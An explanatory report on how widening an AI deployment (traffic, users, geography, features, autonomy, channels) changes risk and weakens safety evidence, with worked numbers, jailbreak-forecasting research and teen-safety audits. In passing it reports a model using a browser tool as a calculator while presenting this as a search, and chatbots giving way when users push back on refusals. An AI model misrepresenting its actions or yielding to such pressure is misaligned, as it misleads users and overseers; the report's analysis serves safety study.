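# Dimensions along which an AI deployment can be widened, and what each does to risk and evidence

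## What a deployment envelope is and the six axes along which it widens

An AI system's *deployment envelope* is the set of limits, at a given time, on its users, places, functions, permissions, channels and volume of use. Developers usually start with a small group of users, one language or city, a few functions and close supervision, then relax these limits as they gain experience. Widening the envelope can increase the harm a system does. It can also weaken the evidence that the system is safe, because that evidence comes from tests and use within the earlier limits.

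A hypothetical payments company has an assistant that answers its customers. In March, 200 adult volunteers in Ireland try it on the company's website. They write in English and it replies in text. It has no tools, so it can't look anything up or change anything. Staff read every conversation the same day. By November, the assistant is a worldwide product. It reads account records, remembers earlier conversations and issues refunds without anyone approving them first, and many people use it inside a partner's shopping app. The underlying model, the trained network that produces the text, is the same in both months.

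Six things changed. Traffic volume grew from about a thousand conversations a week to a million. The user population changed from adult volunteers who knew they were testing something to anyone with an account. Geography expanded from one country and one language to dozens of each. The feature set gained account look-up and memory. Autonomy and permissions grew, as the assistant could only advise in March but now moves money without anyone's approval. There is also a new integration channel. A channel is the route by which people reach a model: the developer's own product, an API (an interface through which other companies' software calls the model), a cloud reseller or a partner's product.

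Each of these is an *axis*, a dimension of the envelope that a developer can in principle widen while holding the others fixed. In practice, widening one axis can widen others. A company that enters thirty countries, for example, will also gain traffic. Describing the axes separately is still useful, because a developer who treats a launch as a single change can't tell which part of it caused harm.

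A *stage* is a period in which the envelope stays fixed while the developer gathers evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out a coarse sequence of stages: research in sandboxed environments, then deployment inside the company, then deployment outside it. An *evidence gate* is a decision point between stages, where somebody judges the results of one stage before the next widening. In *AI-GRACE*, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) propose a method for deciding what an organisation may let an AI agent do (an agent is a system that acts through software tools as well as writing text). Under their method, a protective response may narrow or suspend activity, but any expansion requires a new decision. They also warn that an absence of incidents counts as evidence only if the developer's monitoring could have revealed failures. A pilot with no reported incidents but poor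 logging should therefore not pass a gate.

Ideally, the decision at the gate should rest on a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope in which the case holds. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise ties a safety case to a particular training or deployment context. Scope matters most for widening. The March safety case could be sound and still give little support to the November product, which lies outside its scope. Full safety cases are still rare, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an aspiration, so most gate decisions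 today probably rest on less.

A gate can still apply a definite criterion. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the illustrative example of accepting a given version of a customer-support model for billing disputes only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a serious failure, per conversation, is below 2.5%. If conversations are independent, 119 in a row without a serious failure would meet this criterion. Those conversations would have to be with the customers the claim is about, so a test on 119 Irish volunteers would not support a claim about customers worldwide.

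### From operational design domain to operating envelope

Engineers of automated vehicles have long used a similar idea, the *operational design domain* (ODD). A driving system's ODD is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in, such as road types, speeds, weather, time of day, and region. Some systems monitor whether they are within their ODD, so a car might switch off automated lane changes when traffic becomes heavy.

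Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the ODD from driving to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argued that most audits examined a model's general properties without specifying where and how people would use it. This made risk intractable to evaluate for general-purpose models, which had too many applications, each with its own hazards. Khlaaf contrasted this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements rather than certifying "vehicles" in the abstract. Road geometry is irrelevant to a language model, so Khlaaf's taxonomy uses other headings, including the application, the people involved, the interfaces and other surfaces through which harm can arise, and protected characteristics such as age or disability.

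By 2026 several groups had written versions for agents. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, use the driving term for the use case, the data, the customer population, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. Alongside it they specify the agent's degree of autonomy, the classes of action it may take and the controls that contain it, on the grounds that agents can do far more than carry passengers between two points. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an "Agent Operational Envelope" with five parts: permitted actions, subject domains, safety properties that must always hold, regulatory rules and a level of autonomy. Cuneo and colleagues' "Agent Operating Envelope" adds limits on accounts, counterparties, resources and the duration of the mandate. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic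 AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers specify a bounded mission envelope, also modeled on automated driving.

The terminology is not yet standard. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) uses "operational envelope" for the declared acceptable range of a system's behaviour and "operating environment" for the deployment setting. The deployment envelope as defined above covers the setting and what the developer permits in it, not what the system can do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) centres its framework on that separation.

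The analogy with driving carries over easily to permissions, because software outside the model can withhold a credential or block a payment. It is harder to apply to subject matter, because a car can often detect snow, whereas a text box accepts whatever anyone types. Hsu and colleagues therefore want the agent itself to recognise a request from outside its domain and then halt, refuse or escalate. That limit then depends on the judgement of the same fallible system it is supposed to contain. For platforms on which bank employees build their own agents, Hsu and colleagues concede that the domain is open by construction, and they settle for limiting the autonomy, actions and data available to any agent built there.

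### The same situations in different proportions

An agent's run complies with Tuan and Sanyal's envelope if every step uses a permitted action, stays in a permitted domain and breaks none of the rules. Two deployments whose runs all comply can still differ a good deal in how often they fail, because the permitted situations arise in different proportions in each.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester runs it on 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and on that mix the classifier would score 90.7%. The classifier and the list of permitted inputs were the same throughout, and neither tester made a mistake in the ordinary sense.

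Language models show the same effect. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a user's tasks were like the first test and the rest like the second, the weighted average would be about 87% correct answers. The opposite mix would give about 59%. Both mixes are assumed, not measured from real use. Zhao borrows the term *operational profile* from software engineering for the distribution of demands placed on a system in use. For automated vehicles, Zhao likewise asks for probabilities within the operational design domain, in addition to a list of possible scenarios.

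So an envelope has a border and a distribution inside it. The developer sets the border, but users mostly determine the distribution, which the developer can only measure or try to steer. The distribution can also drift while every formal limit stays the same, for instance when a postal strike fills the payments assistant's queue with refund requests.

### Expected harm

A short formula brings these quantities together:

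**expected harm = N × Σ q(s) p(s) h(s)**

N is *exposure*, the number of opportunities for failure, such as conversations, tool calls or miles. The sum runs over situations s. For each situation, q(s) is its share of all opportunities, p(s) is the chance that the system fails in it, and h(s) is the harm the failure does after any correction. For example, h(s) is smaller for a wrong refund that a clerk reverses within the hour than for the same refund if nobody notices it.

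The middle of the formula is standard in software reliability. Zhao writes the probability of a dangerous failure as a sum over demands, each weighted by how often it occurs. The harm term comes from risk assessment, where Khlaaf follows the usual practice of multiplying a hazard's probability by its severity.

Some invented numbers for the payments assistant show what each term does. Suppose it handles routine questions, where it fails 2% of the time and a failure costs €1, and disputes over a charge, where it fails 5% of the time and a failure costs €40. These two failure rates stay fixed as the deployment widens. The March volunteers bring 95% routine questions and 5% disputes, so expected harm is about €0.12 per conversation, or €119 a week for a thousand conversations. The general public brings 20% disputes. Expected harm per conversation rises to about €0.42, three and a half times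 what it was, but a dashboard that tracked only the overall failure rate would show just a small rise, from 2.15% to 2.6%. At a million conversations a week, the total harm is €416,000. If the company now lets the assistant settle disputes without review, and uncaught errors cost €200 instead of €40, the total passes €2 million a week.

The formula leaves out several things, some of them important. Because it gives an average, it cannot distinguish frequent small losses from a rare catastrophe with the same mean. Failures of one model also tend to cluster, since every copy shares the same weakness, and this makes bad weeks much worse without changing the average. Attackers look for situations in which p(s) and h(s) are high and produce more of them, so q(s) partly depends on the system's weak points. Each p(s) is also an average over the many ways people can phrase and format the same request.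 Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of one older open model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. If a new group of users writes differently, a situation with the same label can have a different p(s).

For a situation outside the old envelope, the old q(s) was roughly zero and the old data provide no estimate of p(s). Reweighting can correct for a change in the proportions of situations already in the data, as Wiesbrock's testers could have done with their cats and dogs, but it cannot supply results for a situation missing from the data, such as an animal that nobody photographed.

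The table gives the terms that each axis should be expected to move, reasoning from the formula alone.

| Axis | Exposure N | Mix q(s) | Chance of failure p(s) | Harm after correction h(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic volume | Rises directly | Steady if the users stay alike | Steady unless load degrades the service | Rises if reviewers fall behind |
| User population | Usually rises | Shifts, often a lot | Changes with users' wording, skill and intent | Rises where users are more vulnerable or less likely to spot an error |
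| Geography | Usually rises | Shifts and gains new situations | Changes with language, local rules and physical conditions | Changes with local law and remedies |
| Feature set | Rises if a task now takes more steps | Gains new situations | Unmeasured for new functions, and may move for old ones | Rises if the feature reaches private data or outside systems |
| Autonomy and permissions | Rises if the agent runs for longer | Changes little at first, then shifts as people delegate more | Rises if early errors carry into later steps | Rises most, as fewer people catch errors and some actions are irreversible |
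| Integration channel | Usually rises | Shifts towards the partner's customers and tasks | Changes with the partner's instructions and filters | Rises if the developer no longer sees the failures |

Increasing traffic volume changes only one term if nothing else changes with it. Widening along any of the other five axes changes more than one, so a developer who measures only one term, such as the failure rate on a test set, will miss part of the change.

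### Awkward cases

Some changes do not fit neatly on one axis. Road type and weather belong to geography because they are part of the physical setting. A robotaxi service that adds motorways in a city it already serves has widened its geography, even though the boundary of its service area has not changed.

A new language belongs to both geography and user population. Adding Polish for customers already in Ireland mainly changes who uses the assistant, while launching in Poland also changes the applicable law and the local institutions. In a small case at a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent for money-laundering checks in shadow mode, alongside the normal process and without deciding anything. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. The written language had raised p(s), and Vietnamese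 law affected h(s) for the bank by making it, not the vendor, liable for a missed match.

A new model version changes the system rather than the envelope. The users, places and permissions can all stay the same while p(s) changes in every situation at once. Zhao separates system changes from changes in use because each can invalidate a different part of an assessment. The practical consequence is much the same, however. Hsu and colleagues say that a new domain, a more consequential class of action, or a model change that can alter tested behaviour ordinarily voids the earlier assurance. A new version therefore needs a gate even when the envelope does not widen.

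As a rough test, the system has changed if last week's users, sending last week's requests, would now get different answers. A new feature can change the system as well as widen the envelope. Memory, for example, widens the envelope by giving the assistant a new function, but it may also alter replies to questions people were already asking. In that case, the old estimates of p(s) need checking along with the new ones. The line between system and envelope is partly a convention here, and Zhao draws it differently, counting permissions and retrieval as part of the system's configuration.

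Removing a human approval step counts as more autonomy even if the agent gains no new permission. Adding a free tier widens the user population and usually increases the volume. If the developer changes the people or the software that grade the assistant's answers, the measured failure rate may jump even though neither the system nor the envelope has changed.

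## Traffic volume: more use of an unchanged system

Traffic volume is the simplest axis, because only N, the exposure, has to grow.

Suppose the payments assistant reveals another customer's details in one conversation in a million. The chance that 10,000 test conversations include at least one such failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%, so the test will almost certainly come out clean. Over a billion conversations, the expected number of failures is 1,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give a daily version: a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any particular day is about 63%, because some days bring two or more and others none.)

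Higher volume also exposes rare failures sooner. At 1,000 conversations a week, the March pilot would have needed about 19 years to reach a million conversations, while the November product reaches that number in a week. Developers may therefore see their rarest failures only after launch. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that nobody observed during development to become prominent in deployment, simply because people use these models so much.

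### What a clean test rules out

A test with no failures still puts a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p and conversations are independent, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives **p ≈ 3/n**. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of a clean test would be less than 5%. Zhao's 119 conversations fit the rule, since 3/119 is about 2.5%.

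| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per billion conversations at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The last column is an upper bound, and the true number may be zero. The bound assumes that the graders recognise every failure. If they catch only half, it doubles to 6/n.

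A bigger test can still miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes testing a new model by taking real past conversations, deleting the old model's last reply and having the new model write another. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases, and its predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of turning up in a million replays.

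A large sample can also mislead for reasons unrelated to its size. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such error in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate later observed in live traffic was 35.2. The paper attributes most of the error to differences between the replay and live environments.

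### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

Counting failures misses differences in how likely each prompt is to cause one. Two prompts may both draw a refusal in testing, although the model would comply with one of them once in 200 tries and with the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such differences to forecast failures at query volumes well beyond those tested. They call the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A tester can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same query. If the behaviour is one particular sentence, the tester can instead compute its probability directly from the model.

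Much of the risk often sits in the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain more extreme ones. To predict how extreme, Jones and colleagues turn to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For many distributions, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

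log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit the line's slope a and intercept b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a, which they convert back into a probability.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries succeeds once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴) and the tenth worst once in a million (10⁻⁶). On a straight line through those two points, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an exponent of about −2.7, a success rate of one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 should succeed about once in 60 tries. A model that looked safe in the test would then face a much more reliable jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its refusals) in deployment than any in the test.

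In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Anthropic models, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

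They also found that a deployment can be very likely to produce the harmful output at least once even when no single query is likely to. In that case, removing the few worst prompts would not be enough to prevent it.

These experiments held the source of the queries fixed and covered at most a thousandfold increase in volume. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on less uniform material, using real user prompts labelled toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The behaviour being forecast was a reply that begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

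Their explanation is that a deployment can contain a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. In one of their constructed experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The fitted line then described only the ordinary prompts. The forecast is also too low when the highest scores rise faster than a straight line. The original study may have had better results partly because one model wrote its queries from similar instructions. Real traffic is more mixed, so a forecast of low risk deserves less trust than a forecast of high risk.

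Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast fits. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, and a gentler form of the training cut it about threefold on the toxic prompts. However, the training changes the model, so the developer no longer has an unchanged system.

Other work improves the inputs to the forecast. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. To avoid so many tries, the researchers alter the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, then reweight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples but requires access to the model's weights. *Prioritizing Repeated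 LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses less compute. It makes extra runs on prompts that testers have already tried a few times, to find failures the first pass missed.

Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but about a one-in-five chance for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A test set with a single wording of each question could easily miss this risk, and a large public will try many wordings without meaning any harm.

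### Failures that arrive together

In practice, failures cluster because copies of a system share the same model, software and suppliers. The discussion so far has left this out by treating conversations as independent.

The effect on the totals is easy to calculate. With N conversations, a failure rate p and an average correlation ρ between any two conversations' failures, the variance of the number of failures is

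N p (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

A system that handles a million conversations a week and fails in one of every thousand averages 1,000 failures a week, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so nearly every week has a similar total. With a correlation of just 0.001, far too small to notice in a pilot, the standard deviation is about 1,000, and weeks with a few failures and weeks with several thousand both become ordinary.

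Correlation also weakens the rule of three. If the danger is a regional power cut or a corrupted database, the relevant trials are days, not conversations. Ninety days without such an event give an upper bound of 3/90 per day, or about one event a month, however many conversations the assistant handled. A gradual ramp-up in traffic during a calm period has the same weakness.

The people who supervise the system can handle a few failures at a time more easily than many. In March, one person reading 200 conversations a day could cover the whole pilot in a working week. At November's volume, the same coverage would take a thousand people. If the company hires fewer, errors stay uncorrected for longer and h(s) rises, even though the assistant is no worse.

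### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog added to congestion on already jammed streets.

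Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that some signals were out by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

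The local transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably mistaking stops for cars. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's percentage. It also reports that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded as well. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, a city official says dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

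Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that two months later about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43. That can be plenty when cars need help at unrelated times. As an illustration, if each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could clear 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, there would be almost no queue. If demand doubled to 200 a minute, the backlog would grow by 60 every minute, and after half an hour a new request would wait about 13 minutes. Cars stopped for that long can block junctions, which may lead to further requests as other cars get stuck behind them.

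A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free certain cars before others. Remote assistance that handles each car separately may be poorly suited to this.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution in its early deployment, and found that it worked during smaller outages. With a larger fleet and a larger outage, the rule contributed to the problem. The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they need fewer confirmations. This reduces the agents' workload when they are busiest, but it also means that cars cross more dark junctions without a human check. Waymo has therefore addressed a problem of volume partly by giving the cars more autonomy.

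### More users, more attackers

Growth can also make a service more worth attacking, even if it is no easier to fool. Suppose it costs €5,000 to find wording that tricks an assistant into issuing a false €20 refund, and that the trick works once per account. With 200 accounts, an attacker could earn at most €4,000, which doesn't cover the cost. With a million accounts, 250 successes would recover it.

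Attackers also retry more than ordinary customers, who will probably give up after a refusal or rephrase the request once or twice. An attacker with a prompt that works once in 10,000 tries can send it 10,000 times, for a 63% chance of at least one success, and then share whatever worked. The share of hostile conversations therefore tends to grow with the service, and a failure rate measured with friendly volunteers will be too low. This is strictly a change in the user population, but it happens even when the developer only meant to raise volume.

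Jones and colleagues leave adversaries who adapt to the model for later research, but they suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, so that a developer could update the forecast as people's queries change instead of relying on a sample taken before traffic grew.

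## User population: from selected testers to the public, minors and vulnerable people

Besides attackers, a pilot with friendly adult volunteers leaves out children, people in serious debt, people who are unwell, and people who trust any fluent answer. When the system opens to the public, these users make different requests, which changes q(s), and some of them suffer more harm from the same reply, which changes h(s).

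A request for a low-calorie diet plan shows how h(s) can change. Many adults could follow such a plan safely. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, an autumn 2026 audit by the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, testers asked for one while posing as a 17-year-old who had been in residential treatment for an eating disorder and had felt faint after sports practice. The same plan could put a girl with that history in hospital, and if she didn't mention it, the model couldn't tell her request from an adult's.

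Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 rate about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The share rated as having this potential was close to zero for software development, about 5.6% for health and about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle. If a coding assistant opened to the public and relationship questions grew from 2% to 10% of its conversations, their contribution to the overall rate would rise from 0.19 to 0.95 percentage points.

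Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300, and potential distortion was more severe when users were more vulnerable. Anthropic measured potential harm, not actual harm. Vulnerable people may also raise harder subjects, so the correlation probably reflects changes in both q(s) and h(s).

### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most widely cited estimates, which are rates among ChatGPT users active in a given week. The Decoder converted these rates into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. According to Common Sense Media, ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, so the table also applies the 2025 rates to that larger number.

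| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and do not add up to a total. The last column is an extrapolation. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for support with serious mental health problems, still cited the 0.15% figure in November 2026.

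OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed definitions of each sign, having outside clinicians review them, and running a system that flags matching conversations in live traffic. Rare conditions are hard to count this way. Suppose a detector catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. If 0.05% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, it would flag about 0.14% of all users, nearly three times the true share. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that the estimates may change materially, but its announcement includes no error rates for the detector. The 0.15% figure probably also misses some people, since it covers only explicit signs and many people only hint.

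These numbers are rough, but they still matter for widening. At a rate of 0.15%, a pilot with 200 people has a 74% chance of including nobody with explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The developer could finish the pilot without learning how the assistant responds to such a person, then have thousands of them as users after launch.

Asking new users about their psychiatric history would not solve this. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots. Only 32.4% mentioned a previous mental illness, while 44.9% described a suspected first episode of a new one. People chose to submit these reports, and some may have left out a relevant history. The percentages therefore do not describe chatbot users in general, but they suggest that a list of known vulnerable users would miss many of the people who come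 to harm.

### How developers tell minors from adults

The cheapest way to check a user's age is to ask for a date of birth. ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, and anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 gets a more restricted version. A child can get the adult version by entering a false date.

OpenAI added age prediction in January 2026 to catch such cases. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use and the age the user stated. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teenage version. Adults misclassified as minors can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have ended up in the teenage version, and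 that Persona may ask some of them for an official ID.

Checking everyone's identity would make it harder to give a false birth date, but every adult would have to submit a document or a face scan to use a chatbot, including adults who want to ask about something private. Predicting users' ages avoids this for most adults but makes more mistakes.

OpenAI's description gives no accuracy figure. The latest public figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system classed about 12% of minors as adults (relayed by The Decoder and by Keegan in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*). Roughly 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that would be about 12 million people. The error rate mattered particularly because OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would write erotic content. Its wellbeing advisory board unanimously opposed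 the plan in January 2026, and OpenAI later postponed the launch.

The 12% covers only one kind of mistake. A classifier like this gives each account a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which an account counts as a minor's. A lower threshold catches more minors but also restricts more adults. The next table assumes a billion users, including 100 million minors. Only the 12% is a reported error rate, and the others are invented.

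| Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Minors in the adult version | Adults in the teenage version | Adults as a share of the teenage version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 30 million | 9 million | 11% |
| 12% | 5% | 12 million | 45 million | 34% |
| 5% | 15% | 5 million | 135 million | 59% |

Adults outnumber minors nine to one here, so even a small error rate among adults affects many people. The imbalance is worse for a product with few young users. If the payments assistant had a million users and 1% were minors, the middle row's error rates would leave 1,200 minors in the adult version and restrict 49,500 adults. About 85% of the accounts in the teenage version would belong to adults. The same classifier, with the same error rates, might therefore be acceptable for a homework app but not for a bank.

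An average miss rate can also hide large differences among minors. Common Sense Media registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved any of the accounts to the teenage version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and its replies acknowledged this. If the classifier missed only 12% of such accounts, and each miss were independent, three misses in a row would occur about once in 600 attempts. It probably does much worse on new accounts with a false adult birth date. Stated age is one of its inputs, so a false age may raise its estimate. A week may also be too short for patterns of use to emerge, and adult testers may not behave online as children do.

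### Parental controls

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, change some settings, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. But the teenager can unlink the account at any time, and Common Sense Media's testers got around the blocked hours by changing the device's time zone. Torney and Radesky write in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that experience with social media suggests most families never adopt such controls or do not understand them. If, for example, a fifth of teenagers had linked accounts and the system detected half of their crises, alerts would reach parents in one crisis in ten.

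Common Sense Media tested the alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Testers posing as teenagers described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI later explained that alerts only work once accounts have been linked for about three hours. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay may explain only part of the result. In weeks of broader testing on other accounts, parent accounts received four alerts. Alerts sent before OpenAI introduced its new teenage version in August 2026 arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. Later alerts arrived within an hour of testing on the subject.

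More sensitive alerts would also have drawbacks. One of the test personas lived with an abusive father, and an alert to him could have put her in danger. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, note that adolescents often fear that telling a professional about a problem will lead to a call to their parents. A teenager who expects the same from a chatbot may tell it less, which makes a crisis harder to detect.

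### Tests with teenage and distressed personas

Developers can also change how the model behaves with minors. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT that should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. To test whether such instructions work, researchers can keep the situation the same and vary either the information the model has about the user or what the user does.

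Mock and colleagues did both. Twelve clinicians helped design 106 scenarios involving teenagers aged 13 to 17, and the researchers expanded these into 983 variants. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. At certain points the researchers copied a conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, for example accepting an offer of help in one and declining it in another. Another model graded the chatbots against 22 safety criteria.

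The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria when age wasn't mentioned, and 24.9% when a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) gave the user's age and asked for extra care. The prompt helped most with emotional dependence, where failures fell from 54% to 15%. It didn't help with indirect signs of suicide risk, where the chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time with or without it, and failures on self-harm stayed near 75%.

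Without the teenage prompt, pushing back against a refusal raised failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points, and this happened with more than 80% of the chatbots. A test set of cooperative users would therefore underestimate p(s) for users who argue.

If age prediction gives 12% of minors the adult version and fail rates match the study's, a rough estimate of the average fail rate across all minors is 0.88 × 24.9% + 0.12 × 43.3%, or about 27.1%. Perfect age detection would lower it only to 24.9%, because most failures would occur in conversations with teenagers whose age had been correctly detected. This suggests that improving the chatbot's behaviour would help more than improving age detection, although the real proportions could differ considerably. The study used developers' APIs, without the extra filters of a consumer product. Its prompt also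 combined the user's age with safety instructions, so the benefit of knowing the age alone is unclear.

Common Sense Media tested the consumer product itself, with 390 mental health prompts before and after the August launch. Psychiatrists had decided beforehand that replies to 201 of the prompts should include a crisis resource. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the share of replies to those prompts that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and on suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%. The share encouraging the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. ChatGPT almost stopped asking follow-up questions, such as whether the user was safe. It still refused sexual roleplay, and it generally refused to supply methods of self-harm.

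It is hard to say how much of this the teenage version caused. Common Sense Media warns that any change to the underlying model would affect the comparison, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) shows that the company began replacing ChatGPT's default model on 6 August. The "before" tests were still running then. Some of the differences are also small. The share of replies offering any professional resource fell from 77% to 74%, which is about six replies out of 201 and could easily be chance. Missing roughly a quarter of the cases that needed a referral would be alarming whether or not the launch made it worse.

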